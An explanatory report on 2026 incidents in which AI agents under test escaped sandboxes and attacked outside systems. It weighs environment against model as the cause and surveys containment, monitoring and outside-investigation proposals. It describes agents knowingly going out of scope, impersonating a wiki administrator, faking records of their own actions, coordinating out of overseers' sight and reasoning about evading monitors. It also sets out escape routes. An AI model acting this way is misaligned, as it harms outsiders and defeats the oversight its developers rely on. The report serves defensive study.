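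Real internet access does not guarantee that an agent will behave realistically. In July, Mythos 5 was on the real internet and wrote that GitHub was probably real, but still treated its targets as part of the exercise. AISI cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Open access therefore leaves much of the problem of simulation awareness unsolved, and when an agent wrongly believes it is in a simulation, its actions have real consequences. Trajectory's agents did recognise that its version of Epoch's website was a copy, which is a weakness of simulations. But agents in Trajectory's sealed environments still tried to disable the fake control, so testers could observe that behaviour without a real website.

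The risk to outsiders seems hard to justify in either case. Trajectory's questions had no answers, so access to Epoch's live site could not help an agent succeed. AISI had a better reason, since its agents needed the internet to download tools, but they did not need to post code or write to strangers. AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default.

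Set-up errors will probably continue even with that rule. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models start with access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to break into. This made the test easier, but it affected nobody outside the test because the internet was off.

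## Weak test environments or model behaviour: which is the nearer hazard

People disagree about whether to blame the incidents of 2026 on badly built test environments or on the models. The table covers nine known cases in which agents acted against outside systems during a test.

| Tester and agent | Access to the internet | Did the agent show that it knew it was out of scope? | Who noticed, and when |
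|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Forced, through unknown flaws in the package service | Yes, often in writing | Hugging Face, during the attack; OpenAI learned its agents were responsible 12 days after they got out |
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Open by mistake | Hardly; it mostly assumed the machines belonged to the test | Anthropic, about seven months later |
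| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, April or later | Open by mistake | It recognised a real company but usually considered itself authorised | Anthropic, by 24 July |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5, April or later | Open by mistake; the agent used credentials it found in the test | At first, but it then decided it was in a simulation | Anthropic, by 24 July |
| Anthropic: internal research model, apparently June | Open by mistake | Only late in the run, when it stopped | Anthropic, by 24 July |
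| OpenAI: unnamed model, date unknown | Open by mistake | No, according to OpenAI | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Meta: reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, date unknown | Open by mistake | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI: mainly Claude Mythos 5, July | Open on purpose | In part; it wrote that GitHub was probably real | AISI, after three days |
| Trajectory Labs: reportedly Gemini 4 Argon, October | Open on purpose | Some agents later recognised a copy of the target and went back to the real site | Epoch AI, hours before Trajectory |

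In eight of the nine cases, the testers had left internet access open, on purpose or by mistake, which seems to support those who blame the environment. But six of those eight tests came from one supplier, Irregular, so they are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are among all testers. In the ninth case, OpenAI's agents had to break out of the test environment, and they did more known damage than the agents in any other case.

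### The case for blaming the environment

The chief executive of Coder makes this case in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. Coder sells controlled environments for programmers and AI agents, so it benefits if customers see sandbox quality as the main problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Premise: a badly built sandbox is easy to break out of, and many sandboxes are badly built.
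- Premise: OpenAI's sandbox had a weak boundary, because its approved exit was a single service that the agents could attack.
- Premise: in a properly configured sandbox, the incident would have gone very differently.
- Conclusion: the break-out mainly reveals a poor sandbox, and the urgent problem is that people can't tell good sandboxes from bad ones.

He supports the point about the boundary with the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public scheme that scores seven layers of protection. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces the limit, and 4 if the thing an agent might misuse does not exist inside the sandbox. He gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2, which means that software enforced the limit but an operator could reconfigure that software. He gives credential protection a 0 or 1. He found too little public information to score three of the seven layers.

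The claim about a properly configured sandbox is therefore plausible but untested. He also accepts that leading models are good at hacking and can be dangerous. He points out that the scheme has no score for what happens after containment fails or how quickly an alert reaches a person. Both mattered at OpenAI, where staff received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

Meta also blamed the environment, as did Anthropic in its first account, which it later qualified. Developers have a commercial interest in this explanation, because a company can repair a test environment and still sell the model. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist whose group works on preventing sandbox escapes, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's explanations were plausible but that outsiders could not fully verify them.

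The best evidence that weak test environments are the nearer hazard is AISI's Zero Energy range, where a set-up error harmed nobody outside the test because internet access was off. A tester can also check that a network connection is closed without understanding the model, which is a great advantage because, as Mickens points out, these models are very hard to understand.

### The case for blaming the models

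OpenAI could have blamed its package service and left it at that. Instead, OpenAI describes the incident as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". A misaligned model acts on aims that its developer did not intend. OpenAI's findings and those of the METR and Redwood researchers support this argument:

- Premise: the instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope.
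- Premise: most of the agents on the message board joined the attack anyway, and none is known to have alerted a human.
- Premise: the agents had to search for unknown flaws to get out, so the flaws do not explain why they were searching.
- Premise: training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour.
- Conclusion: closing one route leaves a model that is likely to look for another.

The agents got back onto the internet within two days of OpenAI's repair in early July, which fits this conclusion. However, the rebuilt service still connected the sandboxes to the outside world, so a weak environment could explain the second break-out just as well.

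Cotra, one of the METR investigators, sees a worrying trend in the models' behaviour. In Dwarkesh's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she says that cheating a year earlier was typically short and opportunistic. For example, a model would find the tests for a program and edit them so that they passed. Later, a model that METR was testing accidentally crashed part of the service supplying its tasks, then spent a few hours trying to hack into METR's systems to restore it. In July, OpenAI's agents kept up joint projects for about five days. They also collected access and tools without a specific use in mind, and some risked their own scores to get information for others.

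Cotra thinks training explains some of the agents' behaviour directly, since they had already exchanged notes through the package service during training. But training can't have rewarded the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face before. She concludes that they combined learned habits with a general ability to plan. If so, a developer can't prevent the next incident just by removing rewards for the actions seen in July.

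OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier", which suggests that a similar one is unlikely. But it names impossible tasks as one of the conditions that led to the incident, and writes that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to make sure every task can be solved as intended. Agents will therefore probably keep getting some impossible tasks.

### Malice, high scores and ignored limits

Press accounts often call these agents "rogue". In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) considers the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. The word also makes it harder to distinguish between malice, the pursuit of a score and the knowing disregard of a limit.

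Suppose the agent in the rainfall task finds that it can reach the weather station's server, which holds the correct averages. If it damages the server to cause harm, it is malicious. If it copies the averages to pass, it is pursuing a score and may never have considered whether it was allowed to copy them. If it writes that the server is off limits and then copies the averages anyway, it is knowingly disregarding a limit.

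The published accounts of the nine cases describe no agent that set out to do harm for its own sake. Score-seeking was common, and several agents also knew, or had good reason to know, that their actions were not allowed. Both were often true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The early Opus 4.6, by contrast, mostly seems to have been mistaken about which machines belonged to the test.

Cotra argues that a model seeks high scores even in tests that do not train it because developers keep models that try hard everywhere. They would discard a model that tried hard only during training, since it would be useless to customers. On this view, score-seeking in tests comes from the same training that makes a model useful, and there is no reason to expect it to stop when testing ends.

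The right fix depends on why the agent misbehaves. Solvable tasks and an approved way to give up remove much of the reason for score-seeking, but they would do little against malice. A clear statement of what is in scope helps an agent that has misunderstood its task. In Anthropic's replays, an explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 completely. Such statements are less reliable with an agent that already knows the rule. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated outsiders after AISI told it that only local systems were in scope.

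For the people affected, the agent's aim makes little difference. Moody describes another case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks. From 26 May, they impersonated one of its administrators. It seems they were seeking help with their tasks, but they still made changes under a copy of the administrator's name. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

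The lack of malice also offers only limited reassurance about deception. Cotra suspects that OpenAI's agents focused on fooling a scorer rather than people because the ExploitGym paper they had read described an AI judge. If it had described human reviewers instead, she thinks the agents would probably have made similarly ambitious plans to deceive humans.

### Changing one factor at a time

The incidents alone cannot establish which hazard is nearer, because each involved both a weakness in the environment and an agent that exploited it. A better test changes one factor and keeps the others the same.

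AISI's tests in July come close to comparing models in the same environment. All the agents had open internet access, but Mythos 5 left its task much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and five other models never did. Thaman's experiment kept the same models but restricted the environment, which removed most of the exploits. The model and the environment therefore each have a large effect when the other stays roughly the same.

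A third factor is the task. Cotra found no particular evidence that working on hacking made the July agents more willing to break rules, and she thinks it mattered much more that their tasks were impossible. She cites a biology task at OpenAI, where an agent that lacked a necessary tool also broke out of its confinement. The attack on Epoch AI's website later in the year fits her view, since it began with impossible mathematics questions.

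Hacking may still have influenced the route the agents took. Their tasks involved real software, so they had a reason to look for information about it online. That led them to the package service. METR could not separate these effects because OpenAI had shut down the main model.

After the incident, OpenAI ran an experiment that kept the hacking tasks but replaced the short, general instructions of its research tests with Codex's harness and instructions. In preliminary results, OpenAI found that the rate of attacks on systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

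This shows that a model's willingness to attack outside systems depends heavily on its instructions and tools, and a developer can change it without retraining. That counts against the idea that such a model will attack outsiders whatever the circumstances. It does not fully support blaming the sandbox either, since the improvement came from changing how the agent behaved rather than closing a way out of the sandbox.

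The "less than 1%" figure is a share of the baseline rate, not of all runs. If the baseline were 40%, for example, the improved rate could be nearly 0.4%, or about 80 agents in a test with 20,000. OpenAI gives neither rate and does not report how many runs it compared.

OpenAI also leaves it unclear whether it ran one comparison or two, because it attributes the harness and instructions to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex in another. It does not name the model. It also did not try the new instructions in the old harness, or the old instructions in the new harness, which could have shown which change mattered more.

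It is also unclear how long the effect lasts or whether it holds when agents interact. In Anthropic's replays, reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within a few steps. OpenAI's agents in July worked for days and urged each other on, and OpenAI does not say whether its experiment included similar conditions.

Testers also need to know how the production instructions affect the score. They have little reason to omit an instruction to stay within bounds if it leaves the score unchanged, but if it makes the agent give up sooner, they have to choose between a safer test and a better estimate of the model's ability. OpenAI does not report this effect.

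### How the factors multiply

A simple formula shows how the environment and the model's behaviour combine:

breaches = runs × share with a reachable weakness × share of those in which the agent uses it × share of those that nobody stops

Suppose a developer carries out 100,000 runs. In 1% of them, or 1,000, the agent can reach a weakness that leads out of the test. It uses the weakness in 2% of those runs, or 20, and nobody stops it in half of these:

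100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 breaches

These percentages are invented, but the total is not far from the rate Anthropic found in the first review of its past tests, which was about four break-ins per 100,000 runs.

Halving any of the factors halves the total to five, so there is no arithmetical reason to work on the environment or the model first. A developer should start with whichever factor is easiest to reduce. If OpenAI's hundredfold reduction applied in full to how often agents use a weakness, the 10 breaches would fall to 0.1. Removing every route to the outside would prevent all breaches, however the agents behaved.

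The factors are hard to separate because whether a weakness is reachable depends partly on how good the agent is at finding it. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites an August test by the security company Trail of Bits, which tried to contain a model called GPT 5.6-Cyber in an ordinary virtual machine, software that imitates a separate computer. The model escaped so often that the tester called for a reassessment of sandboxes in general. Even harmless-looking features, such as a display, gave the model more to attack.

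Suppose a more capable model can find a way out of the sandbox in 5% of the runs instead of 1%. The total rises from 10 breaches to 50, although the sandbox hasn't changed and the model is no more willing to misbehave. A sandbox that was good enough for last year's models may therefore be too weak for today's. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because people can blame the same breakout on a poor environment or a dangerous model, depending on which they expected to change.

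A badly maintained test environment can both contain weaknesses and make agents more willing to exploit them. Missing or broken tools, for example, led OpenAI's models to probe their surroundings.

The chance of stopping an agent also varies. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it improved its search for such behaviour after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues report that the July agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies. An agent that is more determined to get out may therefore also be harder to catch.

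Finally, the formula treats each run as separate. Suppose instead that all 100,000 runs depend on one shared service, which has a 1% chance of having a weakness. There are no breaches unless it has one, in which case the agents can reach it in every run, and the same 2% and 50% give 1,000 breaches. The average is still 10, but the developer will usually see none and may then suffer 1,000 at once. OpenAI's case was more like this, since about 700 agents attacked the same company using routes and credentials they had shared.

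The formula also counts breaches without measuring how bad they are. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May, divides the risk of using agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. According to Anthropic, safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May such access was routine. Anthropic wrote this two months before it discovered its agents' break-ins, so its claim that failures have become less likely deserves some caution.

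### Whether a sandbox can be enough

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tries to judge between the two sides of this argument. He harshly criticises OpenAI for not acting on the message board in late May and for leaving a publicly known flaw unfixed when it rebuilt the package service in July. These are ordinary security failures that better practice would have prevented.

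But Green also notes that agents have continued to escape. In September, after it had begun to strengthen its controls, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had contacted an outside chatbot.

Green's more fundamental worry is that isolated agents can still influence each other. In a passage Willison quotes, he compares this to a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. A worm made of agents would need a message that takes control of an agent, and an agent that passes the message on. The notes in OpenAI's package service already changed the behaviour of the agents that read them. Personal assistants that read email and shared documents could spread such messages in the same way. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, although Green knows of no case outside experiments.

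A sandbox limits which systems an agent can touch, but not what the agent reads through a permitted channel or what it then decides to do. The tester can usually remove the channel by putting the necessary tools inside the sandbox and giving each run its own copy of them. Weak environments are the nearer hazard in testing because a tester can close a network and check that it is closed, but cannot yet predict how a model will behave over thousands of steps.

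That reasoning does not apply to agents in everyday use, because an assistant that helps with email has to be able to receive it. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, therefore separates what an agent can reach from what it may do there. In its example, an agent had permission to use a gym's booking system, with no limit on whose reservations it could act on. If such an agent cancels a stranger's booking, it is using access it was given, so a stronger sandbox would not have stopped it.

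## Proposals for isolating and monitoring tests

In late August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published plans to isolate their tests better and monitor them more closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises its plan, and its technical report on the July incident gives the details. The report lists most of the security measures under the heading "Changes made", although OpenAI was still building some of them.

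### How OpenAI's plan answers the failures of July

Before the incident, each agent worked in a container. Two agents took control of the virtual machines that hosted their containers. Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let an agent out. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from a model to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. To escape, an agent has to find a flaw in the software that imitates the hardware, and that software usually offers less to attack than a shared kernel.

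OpenAI successfully blocked direct internet connections in July, but agents got around the block through the package service. The plan sets network limits on the sandbox and a separate, independent set around the whole cluster. Agents that take over a sandbox would still be restricted by the outer limits, and further controls should stop them from changing those limits.

Suppose two sets of limits each have a 5% chance of containing a flaw that agents can find. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both sets fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if both sets let agents use the same package service, agents can get past both by exploiting a single flaw in that service.

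OpenAI therefore also wants to close indirect routes to the internet. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach it through another system, and they must use a centrally controlled cache when a task needs web content. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that these workloads can still reach.

Closing routes to the internet does not stop agents from creating another message board. OpenAI is responding mainly by building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. It also plans to make unauthorised coordination between runs a reason to escalate an alert.

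OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July but missed the flaws in the package service. It is now developing tools that use its own models to attack the environment regularly. These attacks will cover shared services and configuration as well as individual programs.

The remaining failure was the slow response. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, and ten days later OpenAI was still finding active versions of the model. OpenAI is developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task.

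Until that tool is ready, OpenAI relies on a rule for its staff. Its monitors are meant to notify someone within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, responders following this rule would have paused the activity by about 13:03 UTC, four and a half hours before the runs began to stop.

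### What happened when OpenAI tested the plan

In September, within a month of the new controls, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI had not finished its changes, so the incident is weak evidence against the complete plan. It does show that agents can still exploit configuration errors while a company is looking for them.

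OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company tested its defences while training was paused. OpenAI moved to offline environments and ran a large campaign in which agents tried to break out. The agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that should have been isolated from each other. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

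The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one flaw the agents found in Brotli, a widely used compression program. The flaw could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February without realising that the mistake was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so a tester who had installed every available update would still have had the flaw.

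| OpenAI's measure | Status in late August | Result of tests by late October |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Required for high-risk or untrusted code | Agents escaped; OpenAI fixed the flaws they used |
| Independent network limits | Built, but some workloads still needed upgrades | Agents found new paths to the internet, which OpenAI then closed |
| Restricted shared services | Under way | Agents still communicated between isolated tasks |
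| Automated attacks on the environment | First assessments under way, continuous testing in development | Found unknown flaws and configuration errors |
| Company-wide shutdown tool | In development | OpenAI reported improvements to its shutdown systems, but no measured result |
| Monitoring of chain of thought | Required for training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Tried on the July logs, where it would have raised an alert before the break-in |

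The automated attacks are best supported by evidence, since they found real flaws before training resumed. Those flaws also show that the original virtual machines and network limits were insufficient. The results do not show how many flaws remain.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as reporting that its agents did not find a way online that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that a monitor would notice. Easy routes that a monitor would notice are acceptable only if somebody stops the agent in time.

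METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

By November, OpenAI was presenting containment as one part of a longer process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

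### What monitors can see

Infrastructure alerts respond to events such as an unexpected connection or a new administrator account. They work however the agent explains its actions, but in a hacking test many suspicious events are part of the task. OpenAI is therefore adding decoys to its research environment. In the rainfall task, for example, the tester could leave a fake administrator password in the sandbox. The agent doesn't need the password to calculate monthly averages, so any attempt to use it deserves attention.

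A monitor can also check an agent's actions against the limits of its task. If it checks each action before the harness carries it out, it can prevent harm as well as report it. Anthropic tested several such monitors on the logs of its own incidents, and its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that protect the public version of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, and those in the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked two. OpenAI ran a similar reviewer on logs from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

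These results come from replays of known incidents, and both companies knew what they were looking for. A replay also cannot show what an agent would have done after a monitor blocked its first attempt. The agents that attacked Epoch AI's website repeatedly looked for another route when Trajectory closed one, so a live test should let the agent continue after a block.

Reading an agent's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI did not monitor the chain of thought during the ExploitGym runs in July. In addition to the requirement in the table, it now does so whenever models in the class of GPT-6 Astra use tools, including outside training and tests.

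The method depends on an agent writing down its reasons accurately. Agents often omit them, and Mythos 5's repeated claims about a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor. Further questioning did not establish what the model believed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. If a model's account changes with its audience, a monitor cannot treat it as a reliable record of what the model knew.

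If a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to hide its reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic therefore tries to avoid such training, but found that configuration errors had introduced it into a fraction of its runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes technical changes to reduce the risk. The company also adapted the classifier it uses during training to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

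Infrastructure alerts do not depend on what the agent reports, but they can also fail if agents gain control of the systems that produce them. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for one of the company's monitoring tools.

### Anthropic's changes of 31 August

Anthropic concluded that its outside tests had depended largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent much of the spring strengthening its own systems, for example by blocking outgoing traffic from its clusters by default. That work had left out evaluations, especially those run by other companies. For most evaluations, Anthropic had only checked a sample of logs after the runs ended.

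After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect aggressive attempts to probe or leave a test environment, and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and searched the logs of recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach outside systems. Models had used various configuration errors, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

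Anthropic asked outside evaluators to adopt similar precautions when they test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- **Confinement:** Keep the sandbox off the internet by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
- **Trial escape:** Ask the model to look for a way out under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
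- **Solvable tasks:** Confirm that each task has a solution.
- **Scope:** List the permitted targets and actions in every prompt.
- **Live monitoring:** Give the monitor the same scope, and stop the run if the agent goes beyond it.

Anthropic wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Agents in Irregular's tests did have internet access, but an instruction not to use it would still have applied. Anthropic's replays support this advice, although the effect of such instructions could wear off over a long run.

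Anthropic follows these practices itself. By the end of August, it had resumed outside tests and most of its training, which had been paused for several weeks. Some high-risk training environments remained closed until people could review them, and others until a better classifier was available.

In April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic also paused changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and returned them to training only after they were repaired.

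In an experiment that supports this effort, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. It had misbehaved less before this training. The experiment is stronger evidence for a link between such training and misbehavior than OpenAI's review of its training logs, which had no such comparison. However, a language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment does not show how often the trained model would attack real systems.

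### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

The word "sandbox" can describe anything from a folder with restricted access to a separate machine with no network. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, the scheme from March 2026 that the head of Coder used to judge OpenAI's sandbox, offers a common way to compare them. Unlike the Agent-Eval Checklist, which mainly guards against false scores, it is concerned only with confinement and related controls. Its full scale for the strength of each layer is:

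- 0: nothing enforces a limit.
- 1: the agent can ignore or get round the limit.
- 2: separate software enforces the limit, but an operator can change it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4: the hardware enforces the limit, or the thing the agent might misuse does not exist inside the sandbox.

Suppose two testers build sandboxes for the rainfall task. Anna puts the agent in a well-made virtual machine, keeps all passwords outside it and records everything the agent does, but forgets to close the internet connection. Ben uses a similar machine with no network device. He leaves old passwords on its disk, sets no rules for individual actions and records only the start and stop times of each run.

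| Layer | Anna's sandbox | Ben's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host machine | 4 | 4 |
| Limits on memory, processing and time | 4 | 4 |
| Access to files | 4 | 4 |
| Network access | 0 | 4 |
| Protection of credentials | 4 | 0 |
| Control of individual actions | 2 | 0 |
| Logging | 3 | 1 |
| Total out of 28 | 21 | 17 |

Anna's sandbox has the higher total, but an agent that cannot find the rainfall readings can try to break into the weather station's server directly. Ben's agent would first have to escape from the virtual machine. His poor logs make reward hacking harder to discover, and he should remove the passwords, but his sandbox is much safer for people outside the test.

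The taxonomy avoids this mistake by listing the seven scores separately, without a total. It warns against pairing a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, which it describes as the most common set-up. It proposes combining products and taking the highest score at each layer. Anna, for example, could add a network filter without replacing her virtual machine.

The scheme still has gaps that matter for tests of capable agents. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a guide to its scoring rules, rates protection against an agent reaching other systems as "partial" if either the network layer or the separation from the host scores at least 2. Anna's sandbox would therefore rate "partial" even though its network is completely open.

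Taking the highest score also gives no credit for a second defence. If OpenAI's inner and outer network limits each scored 3, their combined score would still be 3. A kernel-enforced filter could also score 3 while allowing access to a package service that relays requests to the internet, so a tester has to examine the permitted services as well as the filter.

The project's ratings of 26 products need checking because, according to TechRadar, nearly all of them are based on documentation. The project also provides a program that tests a sandbox from the inside. It can expose a false claim about network access, but it cannot detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox.

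### Slower research, less realistic tests and ignored alerts

Stronger isolation takes more computing power and staff time. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic rates the performance overhead as low for containers and high for virtual machines. It rates virtual machines' isolation as excellent only "with correct setup", so testers who use them still have to check the configuration.

Both companies also delayed other work. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold in August and acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features. These costs and delays are easier to measure than the benefits, because nobody knows how many incidents the changes prevented.

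The objection about realism is now weaker for measurements of ability, since GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest range with the internet off. But live monitoring can affect a score too. If a monitor ends a run because the agent went out of scope, the tester has to decide whether to count the run as a failure or exclude it, much as METR did with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some tests may need the internet, and Anthropic will consider these case by case, depending on whether it can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes out of scope.

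The most serious weakness may be how people respond to alerts. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

Such mistakes are likely when most alerts are false. Suppose that 20 out of 100,000 runs involve a real attempt to leave the test. A monitor catches all 20 but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 1,000. Only about one alert in 50 is then real. If each alert takes half an hour to check, staff need about 510 hours to check them all, and they will come to expect false alarms.

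OpenAI's 30-minute rule helps by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. It may help less when they are confident but wrong, as they were in June, when responders traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. OpenAI has not published results on how staff apply the new rule.

Automatic stopping avoids this problem, and the head of Coder argues in TechRadar that nothing else would be fast enough. OpenAI aims to use it in severe cases, and Anthropic's classifier already does it. In the example above, it would end about 1,000 harmless runs, or 1% of the total. That would be a serious nuisance in a product that people depend on, but a tester can usually repeat a run.

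## Proposals for standards, disclosure and outside inspection

OpenAI and Anthropic report on their own new controls, and outsiders can rarely check these reports. Several proposals from 2026 would help outsiders do so, for example by giving them full transcripts, a record of how each test was set up, or access to a developer's offices. METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI is a detailed example of such access.

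### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, eight days after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let the three investigators answer seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed.

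OpenAI also limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the notes that agents had exchanged during training since May and their later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators therefore had no mandate to examine why staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, even though the alert fell within the period.

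The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and the full record of the board, which arrived late on the last day. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

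OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August, and they checked how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They could trace only three of the messages. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

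OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. For a third visit in mid-August, it used a simpler search for any ExploitGym agent that had accessed the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They repeated their check with 100 new messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. They concluded that they now had just over 90% of the activity on the board.

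The fuller data changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully faked some of the records of their own actions. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a project stage, was an agent's name. It usually referred to the agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. A report based on the planned two days would have missed both facts, and the investigators could return only because OpenAI invited them.

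OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, but not the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private version had more than 100 direct excerpts from agents' reasoning, while OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators' statement about redactions, at the top of the public report, is useful because it can warn readers of a gap without revealing what is in it, but readers still have to trust the investigators to judge what is important.

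Even under these terms, the investigators corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They did not see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August.

### What METR had proposed

METR had published its proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement. The proposal deals with propensities, meaning what agents tend to do rather than what they are able to do. Six of the seven questions at OpenAI closely match questions in the proposal. Wijk and colleagues list three further topics from it that their investigation did not cover:

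- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how the developer could correct it.

These omissions matter because the six shared questions concern what happened in July, while the other three help predict what might happen next. Those three are also harder to answer, because an investigator would need records of other incidents, a working copy of the model to experiment on, and access to training data.

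The question about a wider pattern is the most likely to have exposed another incident sooner, because an investigator allowed to ask about similar cases might have found the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over.

The proposal by Wijk and colleagues is voluntary, and they knew that a developer expecting an embarrassing report could decline to invite investigators. A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would solve much of this problem.

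In October, METR proposed terms for assessments not prompted by an incident. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR also wrote that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". With such access in August, the investigators could have searched for the missing transcripts themselves.

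### Records that an evaluator could keep

METR's proposals are aimed at developers, but Irregular's tests failed in an outside firm's environment. An opinion column in SC Media proposes changing the contracts between evaluators and their clients. Its starting point is whether an evaluator that discovers a setup error months after a test can tell each client if the error affected that client's runs.

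The column proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. The record would include:

- the version of the harness or environment;
- the network access that was actually in force;
- the list of permitted targets;
- the model and its safeguards;
- whether the client shared the environment with others;
- where to find the stored evidence.

The contract would then require the evaluator to notify the client of any serious fault in a configuration or shared service that the client's runs had used, even if the evaluator found the fault during another client's test. It would also entitle the client to ask the evaluator to check all the client's past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

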